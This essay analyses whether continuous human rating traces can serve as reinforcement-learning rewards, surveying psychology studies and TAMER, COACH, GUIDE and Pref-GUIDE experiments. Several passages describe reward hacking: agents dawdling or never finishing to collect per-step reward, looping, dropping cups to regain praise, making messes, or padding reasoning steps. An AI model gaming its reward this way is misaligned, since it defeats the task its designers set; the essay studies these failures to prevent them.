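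In the pressure experiment, Ariely also examined how continuous rating affected the later judgments. The live ratings followed the pressure closely, and Ariely reports that giving them had a "moderating impact" on the retrospective evaluations. In psychology, a moderator changes how strongly one factor affects another, but the term doesn't specify whether the effect becomes stronger or weaker. Either is plausible. Judging every moment may remind people of the early ones and give the ending less influence, but feeling their own hand push a slider steadily upward may make the trend more memorable.

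A comparison of averages would not show such an effect. Suppose some people rate their pain live and others don't, and in each group the pain goes through the levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 for half the people and 8, 6, 4 and 2 for the other half. If the people who don't rate live give a judgment halfway between the mean and the final level, they answer 6.5 when the pain rises and 3.5 when it falls. If the people who rate live use only the mean, they answer 5 in both cases. The average judgment is 5 in both groups.

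| Order of the pain | Later judgment without live rating | Later judgment with live rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rising: 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Falling: 8, 6, 4, 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Average of both orders | 5 | 5 |

In this invented case, live rating removes a 3-point order effect, but raters and watchers have the same average. Isik and Vessel compared overall judgments, so they could have missed a change like this.

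Whether rating changes the experience also matters for research on memory. Redelmeier and Kahneman found that the length of a procedure made little difference to remembered pain, but their patients had rated their pain every minute. Perhaps people neglect duration only after giving live ratings. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) provides some evidence against this. In the first study, 32 people rated pleasant and unpleasant film clips live and then judged each clip as a whole. In the second, 96 people watched the same clips without a dial and later ranked them by how much they had contributed to the overall pleasantness or unpleasantness. One group ranked the clips from memory, while the other knew about the ranking in advance and was encouraged to evaluate the clips while watching. Duration had only small effects in both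 studies, so duration neglect doesn't seem to depend on using a dial.

Whether ratings are prompted or continuous may matter too. In *On the making of an experience*, Ariely and Zauberman report two experiments in which the relationship between an experience's pattern and its overall evaluation depended on whether people perceived the experience as one continuous whole or as several parts. A prompt every minute might divide a medical procedure into parts in the patient's mind, while a slider would not. If so, patients using the two methods could remember the same pain differently, even if neither method changed how much it hurt.

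### Separating the effects

Two groups aren't enough to distinguish the effect of divided attention from that of closer attention to feelings, because these effects can cancel out. Adding two more groups would help. The results in this table are invented.

| Task during a sad film | Sadness reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only watch | 70 |
| Turn a dial to match the brightness of the picture | 64 |
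| Pay attention to your feelings, without a dial | 76 |
| Turn a dial to show your sadness | 70 |

The results from all four groups show that using a dial lowered the score by 6 points and attending to feelings raised it by 6. Comparing only the first and last groups would suggest that rating has no effect. To test whether rating also changes memory, researchers could show scenes in two different orders and check whether order affects the later judgments of raters and watchers equally.

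The current evidence on divided attention is mainly a reason to keep the control simple and its display small. Few raters complain of much distraction, but they can easily miss brief events, so distraction is a greater concern when they rate a fast-moving robot than a slow landscape. Paying closer attention to feelings seems unlikely to dampen the response to an absorbing film much, but given Taylor's results with pictures, the same can't be assumed for other material. The case for commitment is mostly theoretical, and the one result that might have supported it can be explained at least as well by fatigue.

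The effect on memory calls for the most care, because Ariely found that rating an experience live affected people's later judgments of it. To test whether a trace predicts how people will remember an experience, researchers should collect at least some of the retrospective ratings from people who did not use the dial.

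## What a trace must satisfy to serve as a reward

An agent adds up its rewards, so using a rating trace as a reward assumes that the sum of momentary ratings is meaningful. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure, and he took the area under its curve as the quantity of happiness. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out the conditions the ratings must meet for this area to be the right total.

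### The conditions for adding ratings

Their theory gives a neutral moment a rating of 0 and starts from three axioms:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an experience doesn't change its total.
- Raising the rating of any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

These axioms hold if and only if some function v ranks experiences correctly by

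total = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is the rating at time t, v(0) = 0, and v never falls as the rating rises. The ratings themselves only need to be in the right order and have the right zero, but nobody can calculate the total without knowing v.

For example, suppose a slider runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. One film has one minute at 90 and nine neutral minutes, and another has six minutes at 60 and four neutral ones. If we add up the points above neutral, the first film scores 40 and the second scores 60. But if a minute at 90 is worth ten minutes at 60, the first film should score 100 to the second's 60. Adding up slider positions assumes that v is a straight line. That assumption follows from a further axiom, that raising two experiences by the same number of points for the same length of time never changes which is better.

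Under the theory, a dial trace must meet three requirements. Each rating must contain everything that matters about its moment, the scale must keep the same zero and units, and the order of the moments can matter only through its effect on the ratings.

The first requirement is easier to meet for feelings than for events. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up feelings instead of activities, since someone tired from tennis would rate the walk lower. The rating must still capture enough about each moment, and in *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) considers a purely hedonic measure inadequate. A single slider captures even less, because it records mixed feelings as neutral.

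When people rate an agent, their ratings can also penalize it twice for one mistake. Suppose a robot leaves a tap running and the sink overflows a minute later. A rater who foresees the flood lowers the slider at once, then lowers it again when the water reaches the floor. If the study were about the rater's own feelings, both drops would belong in the total, because dread is unpleasant too. Double counting is a realistic worry because the Program Analyzer's listeners responded both early and late.

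The second requirement depends on whether people can identify the zero, or neutral point. Kahneman and colleagues describe someone who puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, with one pail warmer than the other. Eventually both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral varies, but the neutral feeling is the same, so Kahneman and colleagues think people can use it to match experiences at different times.

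Dial ratings give less reason for confidence. In Fayn and colleagues' study, people using a mouse rated the same scene about 11 points higher than people using a throttle. The workers who traced violence rated mild films close to the top of the scale. The theory assumes that calibration stays constant. Kahneman and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when situations differ radically, as between infancy and adulthood. A rater whose calibration drifts during an hour also violates it, though to a lesser degree.

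Some evidence suggests that different people use similar scales. During 53 colonoscopies, an observer estimated the patient's discomfort every minute. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later evaluations. The same average calculated from the patients' own ratings correlated at 0.67. But the observer's correlation would be the same if every estimate were two points too low, while the sum of the estimates over a 23-minute procedure would be 46 points too low.

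The third requirement allows for people caring whether an experience gets better or worse, because in the theory any such effect has to appear in the ratings. Relief after severe pain, for example, raises the ratings while it lasts, so the total already includes it. Discounting breaks the requirement because it makes the total depend on the order of the rewards. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 0.8 and then 0.2 give a return of 0.98, while the reverse order gives 0.92. Kahneman and colleagues weight all moments equally because the total isn't a judgment made from any particular point in time.

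People's choices don't follow these rules. After the two cold-water trials, 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat the longer one, even though it was the shorter trial plus 30 seconds of milder pain. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to reward prolonging pain if the pain eases off. A return calculated from the trace would count the extra pain against the longer trial, which is a good argument for using traces.

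The argument applies only where the experience itself is what matters, and Kahneman and colleagues say a separate value judgment has to establish this first. A patient's comfort is a plausible case. The argument doesn't apply to ratings of how well a robot clears a table, because sixty seconds of competent clearing isn't three times as good as twenty seconds that achieve the same result.

### What the distortions do to learning

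If an agent makes a decision every half second, a one-second lag delays each reward by two steps. In the following invented episode, a robot picks up a glass safely at step 3 and drops it at step 8, which ends the episode.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's opinion | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Recorded reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

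The lag removes only the last two steps from the sum. This loss is small in a long episode unless the last event matters most, as it often does.

The damage from misplaced credit depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0, the agent gives step 5 all the credit for the pickup and step 3 none. With γ = 0.99, the return from step 3 still includes 98 percent of the point. Steps 4 and 5 also get credit, but much of it averages out over many episodes, because the reward arrives whatever the robot does after the pickup.

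A reward model can still learn to reward the wrong thing. Two steps after the pickup, the robot's arm is raised above the table, so the model may learn to reward a raised arm. The robot can then get the reward by raising an empty hand.

Hysteresis and anchoring cause a different problem, because they give the same state two rewards. The reward models in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), for example, take only the agent's current state and action as input. If people rate a half-sharp picture 45 while it is sharpening and 55 while it is blurring, such a model predicts 50 when the training data contain equal amounts of each, and 47.5 when they contain three times as much sharpening as blurring. The prediction therefore depends on what the agent did during training and may be wrong once the agent behaves differently.

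Suppose a rater gives a half-tidy room 50 normally and 60 just after seeing it in a mess. Giving the model a short history would let it predict both ratings, but this can reward an agent for making a mess. The agent loses 30 points by accepting a rating of 20 for one step, then gains 10 points for each step at 60 instead of 50, so it earns more overall if the higher rating lasts more than three steps. If seeing the mess only changes how the rater uses the scale, averaging the two ratings is safer than learning them exactly.

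With anchoring, not even the robot's full history explains the difference, because that history doesn't include the slider's previous position. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat a slider value as a measurement that researchers still have to translate into a reward. In their framework, the measurement depends on the state of the person, the interface and the agent. Researchers could train a model with the slider's previous position and the time since the session began as inputs, then hold both constant when using its predictions as rewards.

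Reactivity matters because the labels record how people respond to an agent while holding a slider, and the finished agent will usually work with people who aren't. Holding the slider would change the ranking of equal-length episodes if it reduced enjoyment more during some of the agent's actions than others, but not if the drop were uniform. For example, a robot that hands things to a person is a nuisance to someone whose hand is on a slider, so a model trained on these labels might learn that people dislike being handed things.

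The cold-water experiment offers some reassurance that rating pain doesn't change the experience. When 37 new participants did both trials without rating their pain, 65 percent chose to repeat the longer one, compared with 69 percent of those who used the dial. But the groups were too small to rule out a difference of 20 percentage points, and a choice made afterwards is weak evidence of how the water felt at each moment.

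### Where zero is, and how long an episode lasts

A rater who thinks a robot is doing fine might leave the slider at 60. If the researcher rescales the slider so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1, the robot gets a reward of 0.2 at every step. Suppose the robot also gets 5 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode. The table shows the undiscounted return when an ordinary step is worth 0.2, and how it changes if the researcher moves the zero.

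| Behaviour | Ordinary step +0.2 | Ordinary step 0 | Ordinary step −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 20 steps | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Dawdle and reach it in 60 steps | 17 | 5 | −7 |
| Wander for 100 steps and never reach it | 20 | 0 | −20 |

With the slider at 60, an agent gets more reward by dawdling than by finishing promptly, and the most by never finishing. This happens because the agent collects reward for every step the rater considers "fine so far", not because the rater ranks good and bad moments wrongly. Even the 11-point gap between Fayn and colleagues' mouse and throttle users would be enough to cause the problem, since it comes to 0.22 a step on this scale.

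Subtracting a constant from every reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because each return falls by the same amount. When lengths differ, it can change which behaviour is best. Subtracting too much can make ending an episode early more rewarding than reaching the goal. At −0.2 a step, a robot whose shortest route takes 40 steps earns −3 in total by reaching the goal, but −0.4 if it ends the episode after two steps by driving off the table.

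Knox and Stone found that people's feedback tends to produce the first of these problems. Their trainers pressed keys worth +1 or −1 rather than using dials. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of them had trained Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

If an agent can return to the same state with a positive total reward, it can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop forever. Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. They took 19 reward models from people who had trained a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb a hill, and used each model to train new agents. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents had still learned to collect reward, since their total predicted human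 reward was higher with γ = 1 than with γ = 0 for every model, although they no longer reached the top.

Those trainers had been teaching agents that maximized only immediate reward, so they might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. In a second experiment, new trainers taught a simulated robot to cross a grid while it was already using the discount factor being tested. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback still created one.

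A low discount factor makes circuits less attractive. In the example with 0.2 a step and 5 at the goal, delaying the finish by one step increases the return only if γ is above 5/5.2, or about 0.96. But this conflicts with the treatment of lag, because an agent that ignores future rewards depends most on getting each rating at the right step.

Knox and Stone's other remedy was to make the task continuous by returning the agent to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off future reward. In the example, a robot that finishes every 20 steps collects 27 in 60 steps (12 for the steps and 15 for three goals), compared with 17 for one that dawdles. In their grid experiment, agents with γ = 0.99 did about as well as those with low γ. Of the 19 that learned the route fully, 18 could also reach the goal from all ten tested positions off the usual path, which suggests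 that they had learned something about the goal and not just a sequence of moves. But the positive rewards caused trouble again when Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly planned near the agent's current position.

Researchers who train language models have met the same problem with automatic scores for each step of reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns that a model can get a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent was trained with a fixed weight on its step scores. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, so its step rewards rose while its outcome rewards fell. Phasing out the step scores partway through training prevented this, but the average result across three types of task was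 only slightly better than with outcome rewards alone (0.568 against 0.559).

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which one way of subtracting an average score penalised answers with more steps, until the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. The paper proposes replacing the sum with a minimum. A minimum suits a proof, which one false step can ruin, better than it suits a meal or a film.

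*Cliff* (2026), another method for scoring reasoning, gives two conditions that rule out gains from length alone. A correct answer must get a higher total than any incorrect one, and an incorrect answer must not score higher because the part before its first mistake is longer. The second condition isn't always necessary, because a longer correct part may be real progress. Researchers could check the first condition for a robot before training by comparing the lowest return for success with the highest possible return for failure. The robot's reward of 0.2 a step fails this check, because wandering for 100 steps earns 20.

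### Four meanings of the same number

So far, the ratings have been treated as immediate rewards. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes interpreting such feedback correctly as one of the main difficulties in learning from it. Researchers usually equate the rating with one quantity from reinforcement learning, but at least four are plausible.

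A rating may be an immediate reward for how good the current moment is. It may instead measure how much better or worse the action was than what the agent usually does, or how much progress has been made so far, such as how much of the table is clear. It may also be a forecast of how well things will turn out after the action.

Suppose a person uses a slider to rate a robot as it carries a cup to a table. The robot sets off in the right direction (rated 0.4), takes a wrong turn (0.2), comes back (0.4) and puts the cup down (0.8). The slider never goes below neutral, and the wrong turn gets the lowest rating.

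| Reading of the rating | What the agent does with the 0.2 | What it learns about the wrong turn |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | adds it to the later ratings | going wrong and coming back earns 0.6 each time, so repeat it |
| Judgment against expectation | makes the action more likely, because 0.2 is positive | take it more often |
| Progress so far | subtracts the previous 0.4, leaving −0.2 | avoid it, since coming back only cancels the loss |
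| Expected outcome | compares it with ratings of other actions at the same place | take it only if nothing else there has a higher rating |

Only the third reading gives a clear warning from this episode alone. It may still be wrong, because the rater may have meant something else. A rater who was judging against expectation should have rated the wrong turn below neutral, and the second reading would then have worked.

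Existing systems interpret feedback differently. COACH treats it as a judgment relative to expectation, while GUIDE adds continuous ratings to the task's own reward. TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) interprets TAMER's feedback as an expected outcome, because people already take an action's long-term consequences into account. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as replacing the task's reward. The two descriptions are compatible because the immediate reward and the expected return are equal when γ = 0. They are no longer equivalent if someone reuses the feedback with a higher γ, since the ratings already include future consequences and the agent would count them again.

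For judgments against expectation, the usual term is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q − V, where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return if the agent behaves as usual from s. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, argues that the advantage matches several ways people train agents. For example, people give less praise as the agent improves. If a robot drops half its cups, carrying one safely is better than expected and earns praise. Once the robot rarely drops a cup, a safe carry is expected and earns almost no praise.

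A reward model that treats this praise as a fixed reward would learn that carrying a cup safely is worth less and less. An agent that maximises total praise might then drop a few cups so that its next success impresses the rater again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that any signal defined relative to the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a constant reward.

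Telling raters which of the four to report is sensible but may not be enough, since Hollonquist and Suchman got nearly the same curves from their radio listeners whatever instructions they gave. A better check would be to show raters the same safe delivery by a clumsy robot and by a skilled one. Lower ratings for the skilled robot would suggest that raters were judging each delivery against what they expected of that robot.

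Another test is to have the robot stop halfway through a task it has been doing well. A rater who reports progress should leave the slider where it is, while a rater who compares the robot's behavior with what they expected should soon lower it. Raters would have to press a key to confirm an unchanged position, to rule out inattention.

### When a progress rating is harmless

Rewarding progress can also go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the reward for progress over and over.

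Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. Their solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. A rating of progress can serve as the potential. As with rewards for changes in a rating, the intermediate values cancel. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

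γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start)

If the researcher sets the potential to 0 once the episode has ended, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every route from a given starting point. The extra rewards therefore can't change which route is best. With γ = 1, the robot with the cup starts at a potential of 0 and gets 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2 for its first three moves. It gets −0.4 for the last move, because the potential drops from 0.4 to 0 instead of rising to 0.8. The four extra rewards add up to 0, and an extra loop would add nothing.

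Every way of ending the episode from the same state brings the same final drop, so the drop doesn't punish success more than failure, although the task's own reward has to outweigh it within that step. If the researcher had kept the final 0.8, endings that pleased the rater would have earned a bonus, and the robot might have preferred a failure the rater liked to a success the rater found dull.

Because the cancellation works for any sequence of numbers, it also removes the effect of lag, anchoring and drift on the total. A late or badly placed rating gives poor guidance and can slow learning, but it doesn't change what the agent should ultimately do. This holds if the agent receives differences between recorded ratings, or between a model's predictions of the level of progress. It doesn't hold if a model is trained to predict the changes directly. If the model predicts +0.4 for approaching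 the table and only −0.3 for backing away, because raters were slow to lower the slider, the agent gets a net reward of 0.1 each time it approaches and backs away.

Raw ratings added at every step have no such protection. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that, without knowing more about the task, we can't guarantee that an added reward of any other form will preserve the best behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that do preserve it in a particular task. But a researcher who collects ratings because nobody can write down a good reward is unlikely to know the task well enough to check whether the ratings qualify.

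The language-model paper that warned about repeated steps uses a similar cancellation. Its "Delta" method subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and drops the last score. The return from any step then contains that step's score once, plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps follow. Its "Clip" method subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces anything above 0 with 0, so an extra step cannot add to the return. Knox and Stone rejected purely negative rewards for their agents because any ending would be better for the agent than continuing to lose points, so a trainer could no longer mark some endings as failures.

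Potential-based rewards need a separate reward that defines the task, such as the 5 points for reaching the goal. A rating trace used this way can help an agent find the goal, but without the separate reward, every route from the same start has the same total, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

The zero point still affects how fast an agent learns. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stands still at a potential of 0.6 gets −0.06 per step, while one that stands still at −0.6 gets +0.06. The final ranking of behaviours is the same, but in the second case an agent early in learning may favour standing still. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the effectiveness of potential-based rewards depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make them more effective.

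Potential-based rewards also don't guarantee faster learning. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that they sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary added rewards, but were much less sensitive to the size of the rewards. This would be useful with dials, because some raters move the control far more than others in response to the same thing.

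## Experiments that train agents on live ratings

Most agents that have learned from live human feedback received it through buttons, not dials. Their designers had to deal with feedback that arrived late and with people who rated the same behaviour differently at different times. Both problems also occur with dials.

### Predicting the feedback

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER learns to predict the feedback for taking action a in state s, written Ĥ(s, a), and picks the action with the highest prediction. Because this choice doesn't take into account feedback on later actions, TAMER has to match each signal with the right action.

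To do this, it spreads the signal over a window of recent steps. Each step's weight is the probability that the signal refers to it, given an assumed distribution of delays. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the original linear model with a neural network, so that an agent could learn from the image on the screen. For each step in the window, training reduces

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

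where h is the signal and w is the step's weight. They used the Atari game Bowling, which ran at about 20 steps a second, and treated all delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. One signal therefore trained the predictions for about 76 steps.

Most of those steps had nothing to do with the trainer's approval, but averaging over many throws can separate them from the steps that did. Suppose half the throws are good and get +1, and the other half get −1. A throw from the right spot always comes before a +1, so the predicted rating for it approaches +1. Waiting for the ball to roll comes before +1 and −1 equally often, so its predicted rating stays near 0. The method fails when an irrelevant step regularly accompanies a good one, like the raised arm after a successful pickup.

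Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for fifteen. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. Two standard algorithms that learned only from the game's score had not learned a useful strategy after the same fifteen minutes. Judging a throw seems to take less skill than making one, which favours ratings in general.

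Agents did worse when eight people trained them using an assumed distribution of delays that Knox and Stone had suggested, with an average of about 0.6 seconds. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Knox and Stone's distribution puts less than 1 percent of its weight on delays above 2 seconds, so most of the credit went to steps on which the ball was already rolling. The trainers waited because they couldn't judge the throw before they knew its result, not because they reacted slowly, so a calibration test with dropped cups would not have revealed the delay.

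### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports an experiment that contradicts TAMER's assumption that feedback depends only on the state and the action. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, they rated the dog with a slider that ran from punishment (−50) through "do nothing" (0) to reward (50).

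The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In its first two runs, the dog walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the best route ("good"), depending on the group. In the third run, the dog took the detour in every group. The table shows how people rated the first step of that run.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
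|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. The slider returned to the middle before every rating, so its previous position can't explain the difference.

COACH treats feedback as an advantage, which the experiment supports only loosely. For a dog that had already taken the detour twice, taking it again was no better or worse than usual, so feedback that matched the advantage would have been 0, not −18. People seem to have compared the dog partly with its own past and partly with the route they wanted to teach.

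When feedback arrives, COACH makes the recent action more or less likely in proportion to it. The researchers tested it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action 30 times a second. They matched each signal with the action from 0.2 seconds earlier and gave older actions less and less credit. For ordinary signals, the credit halved about every half second. With a +4 button, the credit halved only about every four minutes, so the trainer could reward everything the robot had done in that time. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. That is fast, but this trainer knew exactly how the algorithm would respond.

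TAMER learned only the simpler behaviours and kept forgetting them. In one test, the researchers gave it a rapid series of rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A single reward of 1 for staying lowers that prediction toward 1, and the robot drives once it falls below 3. In COACH, the same reward would make staying more likely, because any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely.

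COACH leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged when the trainer presses no button. A dial, however, always has a value, so if the trainer left it slightly above neutral, COACH would keep strengthening whatever the robot was doing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that the original COACH can settle on inferior behaviour with each of three types of feedback, including feedback that equals the advantage. They proved that their own version, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

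### Fifty people with a hovering mouse

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, gave raters a continuous scale. The rater hovers a mouse over a window on the screen, and the pointer's position supplies a rating at every step. Fifty adults with no experience of the algorithms or the tasks rated agents in three games:

- In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball and when and how to steer it, and gets a point for each pin.
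- In Find Treasure, it searches a maze that it can see only in part. It gets 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for every step.
- In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch a fleeing opponent in a maze, with the same points.

People rated for ten minutes per game, although *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), which reused the data, reports five minutes for Bowling. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the ratings from the agent's state and action. This reward model then replaced the person for another ten minutes of training.

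GUIDE adds each rating to the game's own reward. Unlike TAMER, it passes the sum to an ordinary learning algorithm that takes later rewards into account (with a discount factor, γ, of 0.99). It also replaces TAMER's window with a fixed shift of 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for the other games. Zhang and colleagues chose these shifts after trying the tasks themselves.

Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a constant delay when ratings are continuous. But when people rated emotional videos, their lags varied widely, even for a single rater. One of the Zhang study's own results also counts against the assumption. Participants took six short cognitive tests before rating, and those with faster reflexes later trained better Hide-and-Seek agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the faster participants' ratings matched the agent's actions more closely. If so, a shift of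 1 second was too short for the slower raters.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of DDPG, the same learning algorithm without human ratings. GUIDE reached DDPG's final level in half the training time. It was also up to 50 percent ahead of a version of Deep TAMER that Zhang and colleagues updated for these games.

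The comparison with DDPG is good evidence that ten minutes of ratings from untrained people can help an agent that otherwise gets little feedback. The comparison with Deep TAMER is harder to interpret because GUIDE's agents had three things that the Deep TAMER agents lacked: continuous ratings, the game's own reward and a learning algorithm that plans ahead. To find out how much the continuous scale contributes, researchers would have to run GUIDE's algorithm with the same game reward but with ratings from buttons.

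Part of the benefit was faster exploration early in training. After two minutes of ratings, GUIDE's agents explored the maze in Find Treasure faster than DDPG's, but by the end of training the two were about equally fast. This fits a common pattern in sparse-reward tasks, where an agent learns almost nothing until it first reaches the goal by chance. A rater who approves of exploring can shorten the time this takes.

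The fifteen people with the best cognitive test scores trained better agents than all fifty participants did on average. Two tests of turning or fitting together shapes in one's head predicted agent performance most clearly. Zhang and colleagues gave the tests before the training, so the agents' performance didn't affect who was in the top fifteen. Even the best raters' agents didn't quite match agents that learned from a dense reward written by experts, which had no noise or delay.

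The choice of games also protected GUIDE from the zero-point problem. Ji and Chen give the range of the ratings as −1 to 1, and the maze deducts 1 point per step, so even a perfect rating at every step only cancels the deduction, and an agent can't gain points by wandering. Bowling has ten rolls however well the agent plays. GUIDE's success therefore doesn't show that raters chose a suitable zero.

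### Turning the ratings into comparisons

Ji and Chen noticed that GUIDE's raters were inconsistent. They used an image-recognition network to summarise three-image clips of play, then plotted the clips on a map that places similar ones close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, more clearly in the maze games than in Bowling. For one rater, they also printed clips that looked almost the same but had very different ratings and came from moments at least 100 steps apart.

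They attribute the differences between neighbouring pieces to raters changing their standards. People may praise an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head straight for the goal. The maps aren't enough to confirm this, because lag, a pointer left in the wrong place and carelessness would also make neighbouring pieces differ. Some of the differences may be correct, since a detour can deserve a good rating at the start of an episode and a bad one when time is nearly up, even though three images of it look the same.

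Comparing the ratings of similar pieces could show whether raters' standards drift or they are merely careless. If standards drift, the difference between two ratings should grow with the time between them, whereas carelessness should produce differences about as large after ten seconds as after five minutes.

Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE method assumes that a rater's standard hardly changes within five seconds. Within a moving five-second window, it compares each of ten consecutive ratings with every other, giving 45 pairs. The behavior with the higher rating in each pair counts as preferred. If the two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the rating range, the pair counts as a tie.

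A reward model r learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that A beats B as

P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If r is 1 for A and 0 for B, P is 73 percent. Training adjusts r until the probabilities fit the pairs as well as possible. Like other ordinal treatments of traces, this method almost cancels slow drift but discards the zero point, so someone has to choose one before an agent can add the rewards.

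Ji and Chen tested the new reward models on agents that had already completed GUIDE's live-rating phase. The agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in each maze game, with either GUIDE's reward model or the new one. The comparison is well controlled because both models learned from the same ratings.

The comparisons did better than GUIDE's direct predictions in all three games for the top fifteen raters, but slightly worse in Find Treasure when all fifty were included. Comparing nearby ratings removes the effect of slow changes in a rater's standard, but it can't correct ratings that are unreliable from one second to the next.

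A second version combines the raters' individual reward models. For each pair of pieces, the share of models that score one piece higher becomes the label for training a new model. If 35 of 50 models score A higher, for example, the label is about 0.7 rather than 1. The new model gave the best results in every game, both for the top fifteen raters and for all fifty. In both maze games it beat the reward written by experts, which Zhang and colleagues had regarded as an upper bound.

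Voting takes far more human time, since ten minutes from each of fifty people is more than eight hours per game. But the extra data can't explain the whole improvement. When Ji and Chen pooled everyone's comparisons to train a single model, it did better than voting in Bowling and worse in the maze games. They think the pooled data contained too many contradictory labels. A simple majority vote, which ignores the size of the majority, also did worse.

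The top fifteen raters made up 30 percent of the group, and their models supplied between 29.9 and 31.0 percent of the winning votes. Models from people with low test scores therefore matched the majority vote about as often as the rest. This is surprising because the top fifteen had been much better at training agents on their own. Ji and Chen suggest that voting keeps what the weaker raters got right and reduces the effect of their errors. Voting, like averaging, would not remove errors that all raters share.

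### What local comparison does with lag

Lag is an error that raters share, and it matters more when nearby ratings are compared. Suppose an agent does well for a minute and badly for the next, and the rater stays around 0.8 and then around 0.2. At two ratings a second, there are 240 ratings. If the window moves one rating at a time, it produces 10,395 comparisons, counting a pair again each time it appears in another window. All but 165 are ties, because both ratings come from the same minute. The model therefore learns which minute was better only from the few seconds around the change.

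The errors from a late rating also fall in those seconds. If the rater takes one second longer than the fixed shift allows for, the first two bad moments are still rated 0.8.

| | On time | One second late |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a winner | 165 | 165 |
| Winner really was better | 165 | 84 |
| Both moments were equally bad | 0 | 81 |

In almost half of the useful comparisons, one bad moment now ranks above another. A model that predicted the ratings directly would have only two wrong labels out of 240.

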